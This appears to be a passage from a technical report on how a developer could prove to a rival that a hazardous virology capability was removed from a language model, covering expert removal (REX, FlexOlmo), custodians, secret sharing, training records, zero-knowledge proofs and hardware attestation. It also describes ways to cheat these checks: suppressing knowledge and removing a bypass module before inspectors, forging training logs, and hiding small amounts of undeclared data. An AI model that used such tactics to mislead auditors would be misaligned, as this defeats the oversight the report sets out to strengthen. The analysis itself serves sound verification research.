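The first step compares biology text with general text because the router picks some experts often for both. The developer learns little from an expert picked for 30 percent of biology tokens and 29 percent of general tokens, but one picked for 12 percent and 2 percent probably does something specific to biology. Jin and colleagues weaken the original experts instead of zeroing them because zeroing would badly damage the model's general ability.

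Most of the penalties in the third step depend on s, the average share of a layer's output that comes from the added experts:

penalty on hazardous text = 6 × max(0, 0.75 − s)

penalty on general text = 1 × max(0, s − 0.02)

If the added experts supply 60 percent of the output on biology text, the penalty is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.9, and it falls to zero once they supply 75 percent. Another penalty applies when an added expert comes close to the top eight on general text. An expert can enter the top eight with a tiny share of the output, and removing it would then hurt the model on general text. If the eighth-best original expert scores 1.05 and the best added expert scores 1.00, the gap is 0.05 short of the required 0.1, so the penalty is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5.

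Training shifted the routing as intended, raising the added experts' share on biology text from between 17 and 27 percent to between 65 and 76 percent across the three models. "Relocating" describes some runs better than others. In four of the six runs, including biology in Qwen3.5, the settings kept the added experts fixed in step 2, so they remained slightly noisy copies of the originals while training changed the originals and the router. In those runs REX copied some knowledge into a removable place and then tried to remove it from the rest of the model.

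### Where the drop in the biology score comes from

Jin and colleagues scored Qwen3.5 on the biology questions of WMDP, where guessing gives 25 percent, and on MMLU for general knowledge:

| Version of the model | Biology | General |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After step 3, with the added experts | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Added experts taken out | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Taken out, then cleaned up with RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
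| Cleaned-up model with the experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Original with only the RMU cleanup | 41.6% | 81.8% |

In the headline comparison, the score falls 48.4 points, from 80.8 to 32.4 percent, when the developer removes the experts. But when the experts were first removed, before the cleanup, the score fell by only 18.9 points, to 62.9 percent, so the remaining model could still answer most of the questions. The cleanup then lowered the score by another 30.5 points, which is 60 percent of the whole fall from 83.2 to 32.4.

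Anyone who compares the files can see that 320 experts are gone, eight from each of 40 layers. The comparison would also show that the cleanup changed weights only in layers 7 to 9, but not whether the change removed knowledge or hid it. An inspector with only the public file could not see that any experts were missing, because that file has the same 256 experts per layer as the original model.

Reattaching the experts brings the score back to 80.8 percent. Jin and colleagues take this as proof that the knowledge sits in those experts, and they describe the result as separation, not destruction. Another explanation seems at least as plausible for much of the gain. The cleanup scrambled experts in three layers, and the added experts give biology tokens a way past them. The 37 unchanged layers could then use the knowledge they still held. If so, the added experts work partly as a bypass, and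 removing them blocks a route to knowledge that remains in the public model. Putting back only the experts in layers 7 to 9 would be a simple test, but Jin and colleagues do not report doing this.

A developer could cheat an inspection by suppressing a capability in the main model, building a small module that gets around the suppression, and then removing the module in front of the inspector. The score on tests of that capability would fall sharply even though the main model still contained the knowledge.

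In a control on another model, Intern-S2, taking out eight randomly chosen original experts per layer left its biology score at 78.9 percent on average over five tries, compared with 79.4 percent before. Taking out the added experts lowered it to 64.3 percent. So the added experts carried something specific to biology, and a verifier with access to the complete model could easily repeat this control.

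The removal also makes the released model worse at ordinary biology. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15 percent of the questions, fell from 86.9 to 66.9 percent, while its score on all other subjects fell only from 81.7 to 79.0 percent. This may be unavoidable, as the strictly filtered models in the SGTM experiments also got worse at neighbouring sciences.

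### Fine-tuning with the experts attached

Jin and colleagues compared three ways to fine-tune on the same 250 million tokens, which is the most useful part of their work for a verifier. They had removed the life sciences from this text, so any gain in biology comes from training on other subjects.

| What the developer fine-tuned | Biology score before | Biology score after |
|---|---|---|
| Original with only the RMU cleanup | 41.6% | 78.8% |
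| Cleaned-up model without the added experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Complete model, with the experts taken out at the end | 32.4% | 42.8% |

After fine-tuning on harmless text, the cleaned-up model without the experts rose from 32.4 to 63.0 percent, almost exactly the 62.9 percent it had scored before the cleanup. The corresponding scores for Intern-S2 were 64.6 percent after fine-tuning and 64.3 before the cleanup. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU cleanup but left the effect of the missing experts in place, which fits the earlier evidence that RMU suppresses knowledge. The third model, Gemma 4, was an exception, reaching 55.7 percent compared with 70.2 before its cleanup.

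Fine-tuning the complete model worked better because the router kept sending biology-related tokens to the added experts, so most of what the training revived or taught went into weights that the developer was about to remove. The remaining 42.8 percent is less concerning because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent on these questions. This was the best result for Qwen3.5, and the method also left the lowest score of all the methods compared in the other five runs, which covered biology and computer security. Its weakest result was 55.0 percent, for biology in Intern-S2.

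Only someone who has the added experts can fine-tune this way. A member of the public who downloads the model and adapts it to a harmless task has to train without them, as in the middle row of the table. Jin and colleagues don't test that exact case, because the middle row starts from the model before its instruction training and a user would start from the finished one. Still, a rise towards 63 percent is the best available guess, so the tests don't support their hope that a released model stays safe when users train it further.

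The REX experiments also never included fine-tuning a public model on hazardous biology text. The appendix describes only the fine-tuning recipe without life sciences, which was used for every comparison. The relearning ratio is therefore unknown for REX. GRAM and SGTM were both tested against this kind of attack, but on much smaller models.

Because removing the added experts is the last step, the developer can commit to the complete fine-tuned model and then to the public one, and the two will match outside those experts. Comparing the files confirms that the experts were removed but doesn't explain the score. Questioning the model wouldn't confirm the removal, because blocking the experts inside the program can give nearly the same score as deleting them. In a check on the computer-security version of Qwen3.5, the score was 27.8 percent with the experts blocked and 27.9 percent with them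 deleted.

### Experts that data owners can withdraw

Verification would be easier if the rest of the model had never learned from the text in question. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built *FlexOlmo*, a mixture-of-experts model with this property, so that hospitals, publishers and other owners of private data could contribute to a shared model without handing over the data, and could leave later.

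Shi and colleagues first trained a public model of 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then receives a copy and adds one expert to each layer, starting from the public expert's weights. The owner trains only the added experts and their router rows on its own data and keeps the public model frozen. Joining the public model and all the added experts into one model requires no further training. The researchers simulated seven owners, with data such as news, computer code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model had 37 billion weights and ran four of its eight experts for each token.

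Taking out one owner's expert removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, because no other weights trained on it. When Shi and colleagues took out the news expert, the score on writing news fell and the scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. Ai2 (2025), the research institute behind the project, quotes its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that an owner could leave without major damage to the model in use.

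This gives the verifier a much better check than REX. The developer commits to the public model before any owner starts training. After an owner withdraws, the verifier confirms that the public model's weights still match that commitment, so nothing from the withdrawn data can have entered them later. One optional step weakens the argument slightly because it adjusts all the router rows on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private ones. Skipping it lowers the average score over 31 tasks only from 52.4 to 51.3.

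The guarantee covers data, however, while a rival cares about capabilities. Shi and colleagues had removed news articles from the public training text, yet the public model still scored 76.0 on writing news, against 80.7 for the complete FlexOlmo. Mathematics was much more separable, with the public model scoring 8.2 and the complete one 48.5, but a copy of the public model trained further on educational texts alone reached 13.6. Removing a virology expert could likewise leave much of the capability in place if the public text or another owner's data covered the subject.

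FlexOlmo also relies on whoever runs the combined model to remove an expert when its owner wants to leave. Ai2 has published FlexOlmo weights, and nobody can withdraw an expert from people who have already downloaded it.

### The developer or a custodian as keeper

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the part, as Mistral does with its encoder. Jin and colleagues propose this for REX, and Roland and colleagues had a similar use in mind for GRAM's modules. A verifier can download the public weights, check that they match a published commitment and run a relearning test. The developer can also commit to the held-back part and later show that the part is unchanged. But the verifier cannot check who has used the part or received a copy. That would require records from inside the developer's systems, and the developer could run the part on a machine that keeps no records. This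 arrangement can support a promise about the public release, but it doesn't show that the developer has given up the capability.

A neutral custodian, such as an international agency, could hold the part instead. When it receives the 20-gigabyte module in the example, the custodian would check the file against the developer's commitment, which takes about 20 seconds. The verifier can later spot-check random blocks to see whether the custodian still has the right file, and each block reveals only 1/20,000 of the module.

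A custodian could also run tests that neither side would let the other run. With temporary access to the complete model, it could put the module back and see whether the virology capability returns, repeat the test with random experts, and try to retrain the model without the module. It could report only the scores. These tests would expose a crude decoy, and the retraining test might expose a bypass.

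But none of this can show that the developer kept no copy. The custodian would also become an attractive target for theft. In Qwen3.5, the eight experts that REX adds to each layer total roughly one billion weights, or two gigabytes, so a thief could carry them on a memory stick and attach them to the public model.

Training data could leak as well as the module itself. Shi and colleagues tried to extract training documents from their mathematics expert module by giving it the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents and checking whether it continued with the original text. They recovered 1.6 percent of the documents, compared with 0.1 percent from a model that had never seen the data. A custodian holding a virology expert module could probably recover a few of the papers it was trained on.

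There seems to be no published case of a developer giving a dangerous part of a model to a neutral custodian, so these checks remain proposals. The hashing and the random checks are ordinary techniques. The difficult parts are finding an institution that both sides trust and deciding what happens when an approved user needs the module. If the custodian runs the complete model for that user, it needs the developer's other weights.

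### Shares that work only together

Secret sharing is a way to avoid trusting a single keeper. A dealer splits a number into shares that reveal nothing on their own. *SecureRouter* (2026), a system for running a model without the user and the provider seeing each other's numbers, uses the simplest kind. The dealer picks a random number as one share and subtracts it from the secret to get the other, wrapping around at a fixed limit. If the secret is 7, the limit is 100 and the random share is 62, the other share is 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps around to 7. Someone who sees only the 45 learns nothing about the secret, since every value from 0 to 99 is equally likely. *CryptPEFT* (2025) describes the same method for any number of parties, all of whom are needed to recover the secret.

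A threshold scheme can recover the secret from only some of the shares. *NOMAI* (2026), a design for training a model jointly while keeping its weights private, uses the best-known one, Shamir secret sharing. The dealer draws a random curve that passes through the secret at zero and gives each party one other point on it. With a straight line, any two points are enough. Suppose the secret is again 7, all arithmetic wraps around at 11, and the line is 7 + 3x. The three parties receive 10, 2 and 5, the values at x = 1, 2 and 3. The first two parties can subtract their values to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which wraps around to 3. The value at zero is then 10 − 3 = 7. A party with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because some line connects that point to every possible secret.

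For the virology module, the dealer would split every weight in this way and give one set of shares each to the developer, the rival and a neutral party. Each set would be about as large as the module itself. No party could rebuild the module alone, and the developer would need the agreement of one of the others. The rival would no longer rely on someone else's report, because it would hold a share that it could refuse to use. It would still have to trust the neutral party not to side with the developer. It could instead insist that all three shares be necessary, but then losing any one share would destroy the module.

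The parties can also use a split module without putting it back together. Adding two split numbers is easy, as each party adds its own shares. Multiplying takes more work. In SecureRouter's approach the parties start with shares of three prepared numbers, a, b and c, where c = ab. To multiply x by y, they jointly reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and then use

xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b)

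With x = 3, y = 5, a = 4, b = 2 and c = 8, this gives 8 − 2 + 12 − 3 = 15. Each multiplication needs its own prepared numbers and an exchange of messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications per token. SecureRouter also assumes that all parties follow the procedure, though they may try to learn what they can from it. That assumption is reasonable for a company and its customer but weak for rival states.

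Splitting has a more basic limitation if the developer trains the whole module first, because it may have kept a complete copy. Splitting the training itself would avoid this, since no complete copy would ever exist. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. They consider cryptographic methods too resource-intensive at this scale, so they divide a model's layers among many participants. Each participant computes only its own block of layers and passes the result on.

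A participant could still collect the blocks one after another by leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, neighbouring participants regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one block ends by multiplying by 3 and the next begins by multiplying by 4, for a combined factor of 12. The participants double the first number and halve the second, giving 6 and 2. Half a minute later they multiply the first by five and divide the second by five, giving 30 and 0.4. Each pair still multiplies to 12, but someone who combines the 6 from the earlier pair with the 0.4 from the later one gets 2.4. In a real model the factors are large random matrices, which the participants discard after use.

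Long and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research tried this on open-weight models of about 0.5 and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before. Making a change every 30 seconds increased response time by 3 percent, memory use by 10 percent and training time by 1.6 percent. An attacker who combined blocks from different times needed at least 60 percent of the tokens required to train the model from scratch to try to repair it by fine-tuning.

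These costs are low enough to be practical, but the protection depends on having many participants. For models with the usual design, the probability that an attacker collects a matching set within T changes is roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where p is the fraction of machines the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each block in use, and S the number of blocks. With p at one percent, two copies, ten blocks and a million changes, this is less than one in a million. With three equal parties p is a third, 3pR is at least one, and the formula gives no protection at all. An arrangement between a developer and a single rival is much closer to the case with three parties. Long and colleagues also protect the whole model from everyone, whereas the developer in the example would keep the other 98 percent of its weights.

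Someone who has most of a model may be able to rebuild the missing part without obtaining any share of it. *PrivDNN* (2026) tests this attack on its scheme, which encrypts only a model's most important neurons and leaves the rest readable. The attacker resets the encrypted weights, then retrains either the whole model or only those weights on a small number of examples. Retraining the whole model always worked better, so a verifier who tests whether a withheld module can be rebuilt should let all the weights change.

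## Training records that an outsider can check

The rival can still suspect that the other 98 percent of the weights contain the capability, whether the developer overwrites the module with zeros, hands it to a custodian or splits it into shares. The developer may have put virology papers into the text it labelled as general, and nothing in the finished file would show it. The rival therefore has to check how the weights were trained.

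A training record is a log that an outsider can check, covering a training run's data, code and intermediate weights. In the example, the developer could use one to support the claim that virology text changed only the module's weights, or that the developer never trained the model on virology text. By contrast, an inspector who watched a missile stage burn did not need a record of where it had been.

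### Why the weights alone cannot settle the question

Researchers often judge an unlearning method by how close the edited weights are to those of a model retrained without the data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that this standard fails because different data can produce the same weights.

Their argument starts from the fact that a training step uses only the average of the slopes over a batch of passages. Suppose that, for some weight, a virology passage has a slope of 0.6 and a cookery passage a slope of 0.2. The average is 0.4. A batch with a passage on tax law (0.5) and one on history (0.3) has the same average, so it changes the weight by the same amount. A substitute batch for a real model has to match on every weight at once, which is harder, but large batches make it easier because their averages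 all settle near the overall mean. If σ² is the total variance of the updates from single passages and b is the number of passages in a batch, then

P(the batch's update is further than ε from the mean) ≤ σ² / (b·ε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the probability that a batch falls more than ε from the mean is at most 10 percent for batches of 1,000 and one percent for batches of 10,000. Two batches within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. A verifier has to tolerate some difference because chips round differently, and it cannot tell which batch the developer used when the difference is within that tolerance.

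Thudi and colleagues call the substitution forging. They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits:

1. Take a training step whose batch contained the example to be hidden.
2. Draw many random batches from the other examples.
3. Compute the update that each would have produced, and write the closest one into the log.

With batches of 1,000, the update forged from substitute examples differed from the real one by about 0.000001. The difference stayed below 0.0001 when the substitutes were drawn from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data. A developer can therefore remove the hidden example from its training log without changing any weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only meaningful claim a developer can make about removing data is that it followed a specific procedure designed for an outsider to audit.

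This result is less of a problem for a whole subject than for a single example, because the proof assumes that the original and substitute data come from the same distribution, and virology papers are not a random sample of general text. Forging also takes extra computation. A developer that tries M candidate batches for each step must compute M extra gradients, so forging a run in which every batch held some virology would take about M times as much computation as the run. If the developer had confined the virology to a short stretch of training, forging would take far less.

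Thudi and colleagues have privacy law in mind, where people may object to the use of their data regardless of what the model can now do. By contrast, a rival worried about weapons cares about what the weights can do. If training on virology-free data produced exactly the same weights, the model would have the same capability, and a clean training history would not reassure the rival. For the rival, the history is only evidence about the weights, though it may be the best evidence available.

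*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects to auditing the procedure because an auditor generally cannot compare the model with a retrained one. It proposes a statistical test on the model's outputs instead. That may suit a privacy claim, but it would not show a rival whether a capability was removed or only suppressed, since outputs can look right until someone fine-tunes the model.

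### Recomputing parts of the run

The oldest kind of record, called proof of learning, dates from 2021. Its purpose was to settle who owns a model, on the theory that only the real trainer would have the intermediate checkpoints. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, adapts it to a question close to the rival's, which is whether a developer used any data besides the trust's. The trust would proceed as follows:

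1. Check with a statistical test that the starting weights are random, because the developer could have trained on other data first.
2. Choose some of the saved checkpoints.
3. Retrain from each chosen checkpoint on the data that the log lists for the next stretch.
4. Reject the record if the result is too far from the next saved checkpoint.

The original scheme defended against a thief who had only the finished model. But Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer accused of hiding data has the whole log and can edit it. Other researchers found ways to produce false logs with little computation.

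*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a stricter version for this case, called proof of training data. It requires a record that only one dataset could have produced and that matches what the developer actually did.

They fix the order of the data to meet the first of these aims. The developer hashes every document, hashes the list of hashes together with a random number, and uses the result as a seed. A public program generates the starting weights and the order of training from that seed. If the developer later removes a document from the list, the seed and the whole order change, so the saved checkpoints no longer match the declared order. The developer also can no longer pick its batches, which it would need to do to forge a record.

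To find out whether the checkpoints are real, Choi and colleagues use an effect they noticed in language models. A model briefly does better on a passage it has just trained on, and the advantage then fades. They measure it as

memorisation = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on the passage)

Memorisation of a passage jumps at the first checkpoint after the passage was due to appear in training if the record is true, but not if the developer invented the checkpoint. Testing one percent of the passages was enough to see this pattern, which was clearer in the larger models but seemed to weaken near the end of training.

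A suspicious segment, meaning the stretch between two checkpoints, then has to be retrained. Since no two runs agree exactly, the verifier works out

reproduction error = (distance between the recomputed and the saved checkpoint) / (average distance the two moved from the previous checkpoint)

If both versions moved about 10 units and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.2 / 10 = 0.02. The verifier learns what error is normal by retraining the same segment several times.

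Choi and colleagues then attacked their own scheme, mainly on a model of 124 million weights trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. In one attack, the developer joins two runs so that the record starts with an honest run and ends with a model trained on undisclosed data. The weights change abruptly where the runs meet, and the later checkpoints show no sign of having memorised the earlier text. If the developer invents intermediate checkpoints to smooth out the change, those checkpoints fail the memorisation test.

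For virology, the most important attack is adding undeclared data. Memorisation tests cannot detect this because the verifier does not have the hidden passages. Retraining exposes the addition if the verifier picks the right segment, and a large addition makes the weights move unusually far, which helps the verifier find that segment. When Choi and colleagues added 5 percent of computer code, or 50 percent more web text, to a single segment, both retraining and the weight movement revealed it. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

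They estimate that their new tests take 1.3 percent as much computation as training, assuming that running a model on a passage takes a third as much as training on it. For the $48 million run in the example, this is $624,000, slightly more than the one percent that counts as cheap here. The estimate excludes retraining, and retraining even one of the 18 segments in their test run would have taken another 5.6 percent of the training computation.

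### Following virology through the log

More frequent checkpoints make each segment cheaper to retrain. Suppose the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens and saved 1,000 checkpoints. At a terabyte each, these fill a petabyte of storage, and the extra values that most training programs keep for each weight would add more. Each segment covers 10 billion tokens and costs $48,000 to retrain. A budget of one percent of the training cost buys ten segments and nothing else. If a share f of the segments contains undeclared virology, the rival's chance of picking at least one of them is about

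1 − (1 − f)¹⁰

The chance is 99.9 percent if half the segments contain some, 40 percent if one in twenty does, and one percent if the developer put it all into a single segment.

A single segment may be enough to hide the text that teaches a dangerous capability. Roland and colleagues taught their GRAM models virology with about 40 million tokens of text, which is 0.4 percent of one segment here. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tried was 5 percent, so nobody knows whether a suspicious rival would detect so small an addition from how the weights changed, or even by retraining the right segment. A larger model might need more text to become dangerous. Spreading the text across every segment would make a random check more likely to pick a segment that contains it, but the effect on each segment would be harder to tell from rounding error. Either way, recomputation is best at catching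 large lies about training data, and a developer may need to hide only a small amount of text to teach a model one narrow subject in detail.

The record is more useful for checking how the developer used the virology data it declares. If the rival retrains a segment with the declared SGTM masks and reaches the saved checkpoint, the developer probably applied those masks. The record would also show how often GRAM's core learned from labelled virology data.

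If the developer froze the core before any virology training, as in the adapter design and FlexOlmo, matching hashes make even this retraining unnecessary. The rival still has to check the developer's claim that the core's own training data contains no virology. If 4 documents in a million were virology papers under a false label, the rival would have to read about 575,000 random documents for a 90 percent chance of finding one, so a program has to read the whole dataset instead. A filter like that of O'Brien and colleagues uses little enough compute for this, but the rival needs access to the data, and the classifier's mistakes would carry over into the check.

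### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Recomputation requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code, and Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can keep these secret. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that assumption, because the verifier would learn only that the developer had computed correctly on the data and weights it committed to.

The developer rewrites the computation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree on at most d points, so if the verifier tests an equation at one point chosen at random from a set of N, a false equation passes the check with a probability of at most d/N. With a degree of 40 and 10¹⁸ points, that is 4 in 10¹⁷. One random check can therefore replace a very long calculation, and further cryptography keeps the numbers hidden. Steps that are not simple arithmetic are harder to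 write as polynomials, so the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, applied this to deletion. Their system produces proofs that the developer trained the model on a committed dataset, that the developer later carried out an agreed unlearning procedure, and that the deleted record is absent from the dataset from then on. They built it for linear and logistic regression and small neural networks. The proof of absence covers only one exact record with its own identifier. This is a serious limitation for virology, because the same facts can be written in many ways. A dishonest developer could also add the same record again under another identifier, a problem they leave aside.

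Proving that every update was computed correctly doesn't prevent forging either, since the developer can choose a convenient batch and then compute on it honestly. According to *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), neither Eisenhofer's system nor an earlier one based on secure hardware solved this. The zkUnlearner system has the developer draw batches with a verifiable random function, which gives a random-looking number and a proof that nobody chose it. It also flags remaining data that would change the model in nearly the same way as the deleted data. Flagging works for a duplicated photograph, but in a model trained on biology, a great many papers might resemble virology closely enough to be flagged.

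The bigger obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. *zkDL* (2023) proves one update, on a batch of 64 examples, in less than a second for a network of 10 million weights. Kaizen, a later system, needs about 15 minutes per update on an image network called VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026). At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 updates would take almost three years, for a network that is tiny by current standards. *zkLLMPoT* calls it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

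Much cheaper proofs exist for narrower claims, and some of these would help the rival.

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that wants something deleted from the private copy of a model on a customer's phone. The company publishes a list of weights to zero. The phone zeroes them, adjusts the other weights by a fixed formula to repair the damage, and generates a proof that it did both. For ViT-B/16, an image model of about 86 million weights, generating the proof took 2 hours on an ordinary server, and checking it took 10 minutes. The paper extrapolates that generating a proof of complete retraining would take 25 million hours, or about 2,900 years.

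In the example, the repair is the useful part, because block hashes can already show the zeroing but can't verify fine-tuning done afterwards. If the developer instead repaired the model with an agreed formula, it could prove that it had done nothing else. In the ViT experiment, accuracy on the phone's own images fell from 81.0 to 74.3 percent after the zeroing and rose to 80.9 percent after the repair. Accuracy on the images to be forgotten stayed at 50.2 percent, almost the same as a retrained model's. Maheri and colleagues note that the proof shows only that the procedure was followed, not that the model forgot the images, and that the phone may still have its old model.

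*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the fine-tuning of a low-rank adapter, the kind of small add-on that Roland and colleagues compared with GRAM. It reports experiments on models with up to 13 billion weights. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update in the adapter's training, but not the earlier training of the frozen model underneath.

Liang and colleagues' scheme does not use the training history. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses texts, and the developer proves what loss the committed model has on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot tune the model to the test. This would let the rival measure how well the model predicts virology papers without seeing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights and a passage of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half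 a second to check. As with any other test score, a high loss may mean that the capability is suppressed rather than removed.

| Method | What the verifier can confirm | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation and memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | The checkpoints fit the declared data | 124 million weights for the attacks, 1 billion for memorisation alone |
| Proof of each update (*zkDL*) | The updates were computed correctly | 10 million |
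| Proof of deletion and repair (Maheri and colleagues) | The owner followed the agreed formula | About 86 million |
| Proof of adapter training (Liao and colleagues) | The adapter's updates were computed correctly | 13 billion |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model has this loss on these texts | 13 billion |

The model in the example has 500 billion weights, 38 times as many as the largest entry and 50,000 times as many as the network in *zkDL*. The two methods that reached 13 billion weights both avoid the original training run. Because r counts only the verifier's spending and the developer pays for the proof, r could stay small even if the proof cost more than the training, but no developer would agree to that.

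### Hardware that signs what it ran

Secure hardware takes less work to check, but the verifier has to trust its manufacturer, which builds a secret signing key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes the code and data it has loaded, then signs the hash together with a random number the verifier has just sent. This signed statement is called an attestation, and the random number stops the developer from replaying an old one. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public list and compares the hash with the developer's commitment.

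Block hashes don't show that the file the developer hashed is the model its servers run. A server with such hardware could address this by hashing the weights when it loads them and signing the result. The rival would learn that the server holds the model without the module, but nothing about the weights themselves. If the chip also signs each answer, a user can tell which model produced it.

Chips could attest to training in a similar way. Each would sign hashes of the weights and data that went into a step and of the weights that came out, creating a chain of signed records from the random starting weights to the finished model. Because the chips sign each result instead of proving it, they do ordinary arithmetic at close to normal speed, so the overhead should be far lower than for zero-knowledge proofs. No published frontier run seems to have such a chain from start to finish, so the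 overhead at that scale is unknown.

The signing key is the weak point of attestation, because the developer owns the chips and can take them apart in private, and anyone who extracts a key can sign whatever they like. That risk may be acceptable between a company and its customers. It is more serious between rival states, because the inspected side has physical possession of the chips and one side's companies may have designed them. Attestation also doesn't prevent forgery by itself. A chip will sign a training step on a batch that the developer picked to imitate another batch, so the rules on random order are still necessary.

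### What proposals for AI agreements would do with the records

In their survey of verification mechanisms, Scher and Thiergart propose that the developer give the full training log to a data centre that both sides trust. Staff there would rerun parts of the run and report whether the log is accurate. They think this could verify practically every property of a training run, including its data and the design of the model. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar scheme in which the verifier holds only hashes and the developer supplies the matching files inside a cluster with no outside connection.

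Such a data centre would need about 1,000 GPUs to rerun ten segments of the example's run in ten days (240,000 GPU-hours), and the machines must be similar enough to the developer's to reproduce its results. Choi and colleagues sketch a way for the verifier to do much less computing. The developer reruns a segment of the verifier's choosing on its own cluster and saves checkpoints much closer together, and the verifier then reruns the training between two adjacent checkpoints. If the segment is split into a thousand parts, the verifier's share costs about $48 instead of $48,000. The method works only if the developer can't prepare a false answer in the meantime, and nobody seems to have tested it at scale.

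Scher and Thiergart also want chips to save occasional snapshots of their memory. Each chip holds only a fragment of a large model, called a shard, and could store a short hash of it or export the shard with a signature. They rate this as moderately feasible, in one to five years. The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which the verifier asks the developer for a training log that would lead to each snapshot. If the verifier can reliably spot a false log, the developer has to reveal the data and settings of every large run it did on those chips. The attacks on proof of learning cast doubt on whether verifiers can do this reliably.

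The five-year estimate by Harack and colleagues is no more optimistic, and it concerns rules on large computations. A promise that one subject is missing from one model is harder to check against a training record, because a violation could be very small.

### What a perfect record leaves open

Even if the technology worked and the rival had a complete and truthful log of the run that produced the model, the rival would still depend on the developer's labels. A proof that text marked as virology changed only the module is worthless if the developer marked some virology as chemistry, or encoded it so that a classifier would not recognise it. The rival would need to inspect the data, or at least have a proof that an agreed classifier examined every document. That would mean proving another enormous computation, and the classifier would still make errors.

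Choi and colleagues say that their protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The model produces the data during training, so the developer cannot fix their order in advance.

The developer also has secrets that a zero-knowledge proof does not protect. Liang et al. and Maheri et al. both assume that the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and parts, is public. This holds for open-weight models, but many companies keep the design of their best models secret. In a trusted data centre, staff or software would see the design and the data, and the developer would have to trust that neither leaks.

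An accurate record of one training run also doesn't show what happened in any other run. The developer could train a second model on undeclared chips, or copy the declared model and fine-tune it on virology later. Attestation shows which model a given server runs, but not what is on a machine without attestation. To let others recompute the run, the developer also has to keep its checkpoints. If virology was ever in the module, those checkpoints still contain it, which undermines the promise of removal.

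## Copies: why deleting a file differs from destroying a missile

Suppose the developer in the example overwrites the virology module on every server, and its training record is complete and truthful. One old backup in an engineer's desk would still restore the whole capability. The rival therefore also needs to know that no other copy remains.

Missile inspectors could keep a running total:

missiles left = missiles declared + missiles hidden or newly built − missiles destroyed

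Burning a missile stage lowered the total by one, and secretly adding a stage required a factory. A rival learns very little by subtracting deleted model files from a total, because making an undeclared copy takes one command. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the whole one-terabyte model takes 13 minutes to copy and the 20-gigabyte module takes 16 seconds.

A hidden copy also matters more than a hidden missile, because a single copy preserves the whole module. If the Soviet Union had kept one of its 1,846 declared missiles, it would have had about 0.05 percent of the force it had promised to destroy.

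An inspector also cannot easily recognise a copy. A search for files with the committed fingerprint fails if the developer has changed a single bit of the copy. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the module to 5 gigabytes and usually leave it working, and an encrypted copy looks like random data.

### Why Barnett calls verified deletion unsolved

In the paper that supplied the one-terabyte figure, Barnett considers models that could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that could. He doubts that a state could prove to others that it had deleted such a model, partly because training produces many copies.

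The number of copies would be a problem even for an honest developer. Copies in the chips' working memory disappear when the power goes off, but checkpoints remain on drives. If the developer had saved 1,000 checkpoints, and each deletion had a 99.9 percent chance of being complete, the chance that all of them were complete would be only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. This estimate is rough because real errors would not be independent, and it leaves out forgotten backups.

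A tamper-proof log of every checkpoint would help, but Barnett points out that weights can also leak through side channels. These are physical signals, such as a chip's power use, that carry information about the numbers it is processing. The developer may want to extract the weights this way, and could do so much more easily than an outsider. Surveillance that starts after training may also come too late, because someone may already have copied the weights.

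He concludes that governments should stop such models from being trained, because they cannot rely on deleting the models afterwards. His table of ways to lose control lists developing such a model as "almost impossible" to reverse.

No published reply seems to dispute this directly. One could object that it asks for too much, since arms control never offered certainty and the INF Treaty let both sides keep their warheads. But the negotiators could accept some uncertainty because small violations would not have changed the military balance, whereas even the smallest violation with a model is a complete copy.

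A better objection is that a copy on a drive does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes chips that inspectors might be able to count. Barnett partly agrees. He says that if a catastrophically dangerous model exists, the chips its developer uses to run models should at least be monitored. He thinks this is much harder than monitoring training, because a few chips are enough to run a model.

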